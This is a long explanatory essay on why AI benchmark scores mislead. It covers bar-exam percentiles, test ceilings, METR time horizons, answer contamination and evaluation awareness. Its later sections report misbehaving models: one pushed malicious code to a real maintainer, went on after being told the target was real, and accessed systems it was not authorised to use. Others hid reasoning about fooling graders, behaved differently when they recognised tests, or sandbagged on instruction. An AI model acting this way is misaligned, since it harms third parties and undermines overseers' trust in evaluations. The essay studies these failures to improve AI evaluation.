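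Treating an all-or-nothing score as proportional to ability is a mistake similar to correcting an airspeed reading for density alone. Both ignore a curve in the relation between the reading and the quantity being measured. The density correction gives too high a speed, while the all-or-nothing score understates how well a model does the individual steps and exaggerates how fast it is improving near the top. The airspeed error is easier to correct, because the full formula holds for any aircraft below Mach 1, whereas p^10 is only a rough guide to most real tasks.

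### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

A closer parallel to the airspeed error is a test score that someone converts with the wrong table. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297 out of 400, well above the highest pass mark of 273. (OpenAI's figure was 298.)

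The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's report gave no source for the conversion, but located a chart that nearly matched it. The chart, for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam.

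Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple-choice half | Essay half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th for the last group, which is the figure in its conversion table for a score of 300.)

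The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. The July figure does not rely on these assumptions and is more than 20 points below the February one. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected the new estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but the difference between the February and July candidates does not depend on GPT-4's performance.

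The score itself is reliable only for the multiple-choice half. When Martínez repeated that half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original test. Even this result depended on the instructions, ranging from 70.9% with a bare request to 79.5% with worked examples. For the essays, the original researchers compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland. They reported no formal marking guide and lacked official graders' training, so the essay score could be wrong even before anyone converts it to a percentile.

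The correction to the multiple-choice half closely resembles the density-only correction. The score was sound, but converting it to a percentile made it look too impressive, and a better conversion table fixed this without a new test. Unlike an aircraft's true speed, though, a bar exam percentile depends on the group used for comparison. The 90th percentile was roughly right for people who sat the exam in February, but misleading for test takers in general and more so for qualified lawyers. Even the 45th percentile would compare GPT-4 with those lawyers only on passing the exam, which covers little of the work they do.

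## AI tests that run out of hard tasks

A better conversion table could correct GPT-4's bar exam percentile because the model scored well short of full marks, but no table can help once a model answers nearly every question correctly. A test's ceiling is the level of ability above which it no longer separates models, and models reached the ceilings of several well-known tests in 2026. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

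### Scores near 100%

Exam designers often describe a test with a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped response curve. In the simplest version every question has the same difficulty, b, and a model with ability θ gets a share s of them right:

s = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

Turning this around gives the ability for any score:

θ − b = ln(s/(1 − s))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is zero when the model gets half the questions right, and it has no upper limit.

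| Score | Ability above the test's difficulty (log-odds) | Ability per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 |

A percentage point at 98% represents nearly 13 times as much ability as a point at 50%.

High scores can look precise because they vary less by chance. On a test of 500 questions, the typical chance error is about 2.2 points at a score of 50% and only 0.6 points at 98%. But when ability is measured in log-odds, the error is larger at the high score, at 0.32 compared with 0.09 at 50%. An evaluator would need nearly 13 times as many questions to measure ability as precisely at 98% as at 50%.

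A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's success rate but no upper limit. If a model gets all 50 questions right, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 94% of similar questions, because a model with a lower success rate would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The true rate could also be 99.9%.

Whether a model reaches the ceiling can also depend on the software that connects it to the test. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, with the standard software of the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% with a different adapter. Anyone who saw only the lower score would think the model was still far from the ceiling.

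### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, and the models never give those same wrong answers. A model that is always right then scores 97%, one that is right 99% of the time scores 96.0%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time scores 96.9%. The 99.9% model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the 99% model, but its score is less than a percentage point higher.

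An evaluator who doesn't know about the wrong answers in the key will think models can still gain three or four points. The formula will also underestimate the models' ability, converting a score of 96.0% to 3.19 when the true value is 4.60. A score above 97% would be a bad sign, because a model could get it only by matching wrong answers, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

Evaluators often do not know a test's error rate. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. Claude Mythos Preview, announced by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, scored 93.9% on it. In an online discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, one reader thought that the highest achievable score was unknown but well below 100%, and that estimates based on the model's score therefore "could really be anything".

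The formula supports this reader's view. A score of 93.9% implies an ability 2.7 units above the test's difficulty if the highest possible score is 100%, 4.4 units above if it is 95%, and 6.8 units above if it is 94%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

One way to compare models across a wide range of ability is to give them tasks that vary greatly in difficulty. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, ranks its tasks by how long they take a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. (It is not the length of time that the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people.)

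METR's graph of time horizons against release dates is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the team behind the forecast AI 2027, who called the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task's length would be two hours. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

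A typical task has about four human attempts. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's value instead.

Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

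Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours. A β of about 0.6 fits METR's published results for the model. On that curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 1 hour and 11 minutes, and 37% of the time on 30-hour tasks. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR could not test the model where the curve predicts almost certain failure, and had to rely on the curve's assumed shape beyond that length.

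Small errors in the success rate also change the time horizon more on such a shallow curve. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, its time horizon would be about 17 hours, not 12.

Even a well-measured horizon averages over tasks that suit the model to different degrees. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

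### The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so one task's result could change the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

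The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, as expected near a ceiling. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample leaves out the few long tasks that the model fails, little remains to limit how high the estimate can go.

METR has since extended its tests. On 20 November it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

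*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The interval METR gave for Mythos Preview in May includes 40 hours, so that earlier test could not rule out that the model had already reached this level.

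### METR's review of its own estimates

In March 2026 METR published an analysis by Alexander Barry of how much its horizon estimates depend on statistical choices. METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry used Opus 4.6 as his main example because it was the model nearest the end of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
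|---|---|
| Different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Allowing for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for leading models, possibly 0–60% |
| Treating tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |

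Noise in the task lengths can bias results on the longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a human time were within a factor of 4. Many of the longest recorded lengths are probably too long by chance, so a model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it has done.

To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra noise to the data, measured how the time horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain. When he added about as much noise as the data already contained, the results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

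Leaving out the public tasks as well reduced the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half the original figure. This is close to the lower end of the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Ajeya Cotra of METR quoted for the model in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, also in March. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the lower estimate only showed how much a few tasks could matter.

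The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so even a few of them flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed all the results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the headline figure for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon, fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR had too few very long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

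Other corrections would raise the estimates. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's noise correction is about as large in the opposite direction, so the published figures are not clearly too high.

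### Whether the trend is more reliable

METR's defence is that the chart was meant to measure the rate of progress. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimated at 4 hours and 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He considered the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, much more important than any one model's figure.

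Simple arithmetic supports him over long periods. If the true value of every time horizon is 30% lower than the measured one, the doubling time does not change. If only the newest measurement is that far off, the error is about half a doubling. At one doubling every seven months, there were 12 doublings between 2019 and 2026, so this error makes little difference.

The recent trend is less certain. At one doubling every four months, a year contains only three doublings, so removing half of one would lengthen the doubling time to nearly five months. Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that METR had not timed people on most of its longer tasks and so could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

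ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the times recorded for humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

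Nguyen and Fithian accept that the plotted horizons have grown exponentially, but question whether the same proportional increase always represents the same amount of progress. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger one. Their method also predicted success on unseen tasks better than one that assumed a straight line.

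The models' estimated abilities, rescaled but not converted to human time, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability on this kind of task even where its figures in minutes or hours are wrong.

But ability on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from another index of AI capability. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

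Naam's ratios combine extrapolation error with the difference between tidy test tasks and real work, so they do not show how much each contributes. Large differences between kinds of work are plausible, since METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. In its November tests, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The long-run trend is good evidence about well-defined software tasks but much weaker evidence about work that requires this kind of judgement.

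### Harder tasks and cleaner questions

Evaluators can raise a test's ceiling by adding harder tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, where the upper limit had been more than four times the estimate. But METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

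Measuring human times becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and METR could use only the successful ones. Nguyen and Fithian add that, for tasks longer than a day, difficulty may rise unusually slowly or quickly with human time. In that case, extending the old straight line would give misleading horizons even if METR knew exactly how long each task takes people.

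Another remedy is to remove faulty questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, now has an official refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Removing faulty questions brings a test's highest attainable score closer to 100%, but does not make the remaining questions harder. Reviewers can also miss errors if they check only the questions on which strong models' answers differ from the answer key, because the models may have learned the same mistakes.

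Even a few faulty tasks can matter when a test measures high reliability. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks kept every model from scoring above 98%, METR's method would give them all a 99% time horizon of zero.

### Putting several tests on one scale

Evaluators can also combine an old test with harder ones. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), placed many tests on a common scale, and the research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model one ability, θ, and each test a difficulty, b, and a steepness, a:

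s = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer estimates all these values together from the scores of many models on many tests. No model has to take every test, but enough models must take more than one to connect the tests.

Suppose two tests have a steepness of 1, and a model scores 80% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one. The log-odds of these scores are 1.39 and −1.39, so the harder test is 2.77 units more difficult. A newer model scores 60% on the harder test, which puts it 3.18 units above the difficulty of the easier test. Evaluators can therefore place the newer model on the common scale without giving it the easier test, on which it would probably score about 96%.

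This assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that the difference in difficulty is the same for every model. If the older model had practised questions like those on the easier test, and would otherwise have scored only 70% on it, the true difference in difficulty would be 2.23 units. The newer model, and any other model placed on the scale through the harder test, would then be placed 0.54 units too high. The calibration of the XS-1's nose boom had a similar weakness because it depended on the calibration of the wing boom.

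Comparing the difficulty of two tests requires models that have taken both and scored well away from 0% and 100%. If these models all score about 99% on the easier test, a few lucky answers or faulty questions could considerably change the estimated difference in difficulty. Adding a harder test therefore does not help much if the only models that have taken both are at the old test's ceiling.

A single index can also hide differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall index therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order for software engineering.

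Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch can combine so many tests because its index is not tied to an outside measure such as human time, which also makes its units harder to interpret. Some analysts convert an index to hours. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* does this by fitting a line between an index that Anthropic publishes and the logarithm of the time horizon. It estimated 33.8 hours for the launch version of Mythos Preview, down from 40.3 before Anthropic published new data. Both estimates are well beyond the 16-hour limit of what METR considered reliable, so both depend on the line continuing past the range where anyone could check it.

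### Lower bounds from a test at its ceiling

A test at its ceiling resembles the XF-88's Machmeter in its flat range, except that evaluators can add harder tasks to tell models apart again. Both readings can still give a minimum. The XF-88's minimum was about Mach 0.975, too low to show that the aircraft had passed Mach 1. An AI test's minimum can be more useful if its hardest tasks are hard enough to cover the capability in question. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

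These successes are evidence that the model could do some software work that takes people at least 8 hours, even though its time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 hours to 66. The evidence depends on the solutions being genuine and the task lengths being roughly right. METR has people review suspicious runs for cheating, but it had measured human times for few of its longest tasks, so the 8-hour minimum is less certain than the successes.

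## AI models that respond to the test itself

An AI model can distort its own score in several ways, including cheating, much as the XS-1's bow waves disturbed the air at its static holes. A model looks more capable than it is if it saw the answers in training or satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour usually looks safer than it is, and may also look less capable.

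### Answers seen in training

When test answers end up in a model's training data, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's imaginary coding benchmark, evaluators call it contamination. Suppose that a model could work out a share s of the answers and has memorised a share x of the rest. Its score is then:

score = s + x(1 − s)

A model that can work out 60% of the answers and has memorised a quarter of the rest scores 70%. Memorising a quarter of the rest adds only about one point to the score of a model that can work out 95%.

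Evaluators can estimate x by testing the model on new questions. If it scores 70% on the old ones and 60% on the new ones, x is 0.10/0.40, or a quarter. But this works only if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure. A few influential tasks can also produce a gap between the scores, as Barry suspected when he left out METR's public tasks.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's tests and risks, includes blocklists for two tests, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. A blocklist can keep a model away from pages that contain the answers, but it doesn't help if the model has already memorised them.

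### Credit without doing the task

An automated scorer checks only some signs of success. If it runs ten checks on a program, code that passes all ten gets full marks, even if it does not do what the task required. The contamination formula applies here too, with x as the share of otherwise failed tasks on which the model gets credit.

This error matters most on the hardest tasks. Suppose x is 10%. On tasks a model can really do 90% of the time, it scores 91%, and about 1% of its successes are false. On tasks it can really do 5% of the time, it scores 14.5%, and about two-thirds of its successes are false. False successes on METR's few very long tasks could therefore raise a time horizon considerably.

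Models may exploit the scorer slightly more often when they reason more before answering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models at different levels of reasoning effort and found a weak positive relation, whose size varied a lot between models.

Evaluators look for exploits by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this does not catch every case. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes reasoned about how a grader would judge its work without writing that reasoning down, including when it tried to fool an automated check. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity.

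### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Usually a second model, the judge, reads the chain of thought and scores it. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs the judge to count even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", and to prefer a false alarm to a miss. Stricter instructions would give a lower rate for the same transcripts.

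Researchers can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for, or look for signs of test awareness in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took the second approach with probes, simple formulas used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones based on that activity. In all six open models studied, the best probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what they do.

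Anthropic's newest measure tries to connect a model's awareness of being tested to the choices it makes. According to the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigating model reviews each transcript with tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores at least 6, which requires a link between awareness and a particular choice.

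These methods give very different rates:

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share of transcripts or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated suspicion of a test | About 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Private consideration of being in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated suspicion of an alignment test | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Correct identification of that test when asked | 45% |
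| GPT-6 Astra | Awareness at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 43% |

The first figure comes from Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), the second from the summary of the Mythos Preview card, and the GPT-6 Astra figure from Forkast, which attributes it to the testing organisation Apollo Research. The two rows for Mythos 5 come from the same tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. An alignment test checks whether a model acts as intended and stays within its set limits. Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of such a test, but could often identify one when asked.

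The test material can affect results as much as the method does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models stated awareness in fewer than 5% of transcripts under every condition. Comparing that result with the 43% for Mythos 5.2 would show little about how the models differ.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. This is only a correlation. A crude request for help with a crime may both look like a test and deserve a refusal, so the model might have refused it even if it didn't suspect a test.

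Researchers can separate the effect of a model's awareness of being tested from the effect of the request by changing only the awareness. They average the model's internal activity over test prompts, subtract the average over ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as the direction that represents being tested. They then reduce activity in that direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, and check whether its behaviour changes.

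One way to check that steering works is to use it where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering then made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. But Hua and colleagues created this difference deliberately, and one that develops by accident may be harder to remove.

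Anthropic steered Mythos Preview to reduce its representations of being tested, being monitored and pretending to be aligned. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the outside summary, the model then cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, so the unsteered tests had made it look safer on those measures. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

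In the same experiments, more awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour across six steering conditions, which fits this account badly. Six conditions are few, and steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to awareness, but the result is a reason not to assume that awareness always makes behaviour look better.

Other researchers doubt that a model's awareness of being tested matters much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said that they were in a test, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently, so a model could be very good at spotting tests without changing its behaviour in response.

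Anthropic similarly reported in its card for Sonnet 5 that the model stated awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models and could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. A result can also hold after transcripts with stated awareness are removed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* compared how models reasoned about a preference that came from the user and one that came through a tool. The difference remained when the researchers left out those transcripts, and in Kimi K2.6 it grew from 0.215 to 0.241.

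These findings are compatible if awareness of being tested affects some behaviours but not others. Steering changed how readily Mythos Preview helped with misuse, so an evaluator should distrust a good score on that measure more than a good score on deception. Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction for Mythos 5.2, cheema complains. Knowing that awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts does not help much without knowing what the choices were.

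### The AISI replays

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm.

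Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They condensed the transcript, up to the point where the model was about to submit its code, into the kind of summary the model uses to keep track of a long task. They then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions.

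After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It continued the attack in every run observed, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If a belief that the target was simulated had driven the attacks, evidence that the target was real should have reduced them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the influence ran mostly the other way, and that the model concluded the target was simulated because this let it finish its task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found, from Mythos 5 and other models, supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. More generally, a model that says "this is a test" may be making an excuse for what it was going to do anyway. The replays were themselves simulated,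 though, so they can't rule out that the model recognised this without saying so.

AISI distinguishes between a model thinking that its surroundings are simulated and a model recognising that its alignment is being tested. The first may attack more freely than it would in real use and so appear less safe than it is, while the second may hold back and appear safer. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation can also cause real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

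AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
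| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its reasoning, and a longer test might have raised its 8%. In both cases, limited ability made the model look safer.

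The improvement in Claude models after Mythos 5 is harder to interpret, because the newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. AISI says it cannot tell whether the improvement reflects better alignment or greater awareness of being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness explains the change.

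Suppose that Mythos 5.1 was as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacked once it recognised the test. To bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of the runs in which it would otherwise have attacked. If it had recognised the test in a random half of the runs, the rate would still have been 30%. But a model may become suspicious precisely when an attack looks tempting, and then a modest overall rate of recognition could prevent most of the attacks during testing.

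GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be higher than its rate in a real exercise, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results. On OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI had reported 0% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. AISI's results put the two models in the reverse order. The tests differ in too many ways to say whether awareness caused this, but neither result alone supports a ranking of the two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider such an absence alongside the findings on awareness.

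### Capability scores that are too low

Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools and other help evaluators use to try to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For example, changing the software that connected GPT-6 Astra to the ARC-AGI-3 test raised its score by 37 points. Repeating the test with the standard software would not have revealed the problem.

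Safeguards can lower a score too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators' tests of a model that blocked some prompts as risky. Depending on how they used it, the model either refused those prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure, and some had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The score with refusals may be the right one for users, but it is too low as a measure of what the model could do without its safeguards.

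OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests of dangerous knowledge, since a model may refuse questions it could answer. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and refuses another 25%, it scores 85%. This is an upper bound on the model's ability if the scoring is otherwise sound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

For Sonnet 5's tests on biological weapons, Anthropic ran several versions of the model from different stages of training, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This reduces the risk of missing an ability, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three equally capable versions each get about half of 100 questions right, the best score will be about four points too high on average. Overestimating an ability is safer than underestimating it when the purpose is to rule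 out a dangerous one.

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sify reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes do this undetected when OpenAI's researchers instructed it to, which doesn't show that it would do so without instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging, although monitoring can miss cases.

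### Whether these errors grow near a threshold

The XS-1's position error grew as the aircraft approached Mach 1. The best reason to expect a similar pattern in AI tests is that more capable models seem better at recognising them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites evidence that this awareness increases with model size and with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. By the internal measure cheema describes, awareness also rose through successive Claude models, from 32% in Opus 5 to 35% in Mythos 5.1, 36% in Opus 5.5 and 43% in Mythos 5.2.

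These comparisons show only that ability and test detection rise together. Each new Claude model had different training as well as more ability, and that training may have included material that discusses tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models from seven families and found that detection depended on model family and type of training as well as size.

The trend has exceptions. Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested more often than earlier models, although it was less capable than Mythos 5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) found less unprompted awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in the older Sonnet 4.5. A developer therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a standard amount for awareness based on the model's ability.

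Even if awareness of being tested rises with ability, it need not rise at the point where a company has set its threshold. The kind of test may matter more. Fortune reports that Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion especially often in unusual scenarios, and tests for dangerous behaviour tend to be unusual. Models well below the threshold, as well as those near it, could therefore be highly aware of being tested on them.

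The other errors follow different patterns. Contamination adds fewer points as a model's real score rises. Exploiting the scorer distorts results most on tasks the model can barely do, so it is likely to be worst near a threshold that depends on success at the hardest tasks in the test. Weak elicitation can occur at any level of ability.

A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier in Anthropic's account of a test of online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have reached its ceiling. The company did not cite evaluation awareness as a reason for distrusting the score.

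Evaluators can reduce a model's awareness of being tested by making tests more realistic, whereas the NACA could not stop the XS-1 from disturbing the air. Souly described a test setting that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. A later model may notice differences that those models missed, so evaluators would have to check the setting again for each new model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

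## Checking an AI breakthrough by something other than the test

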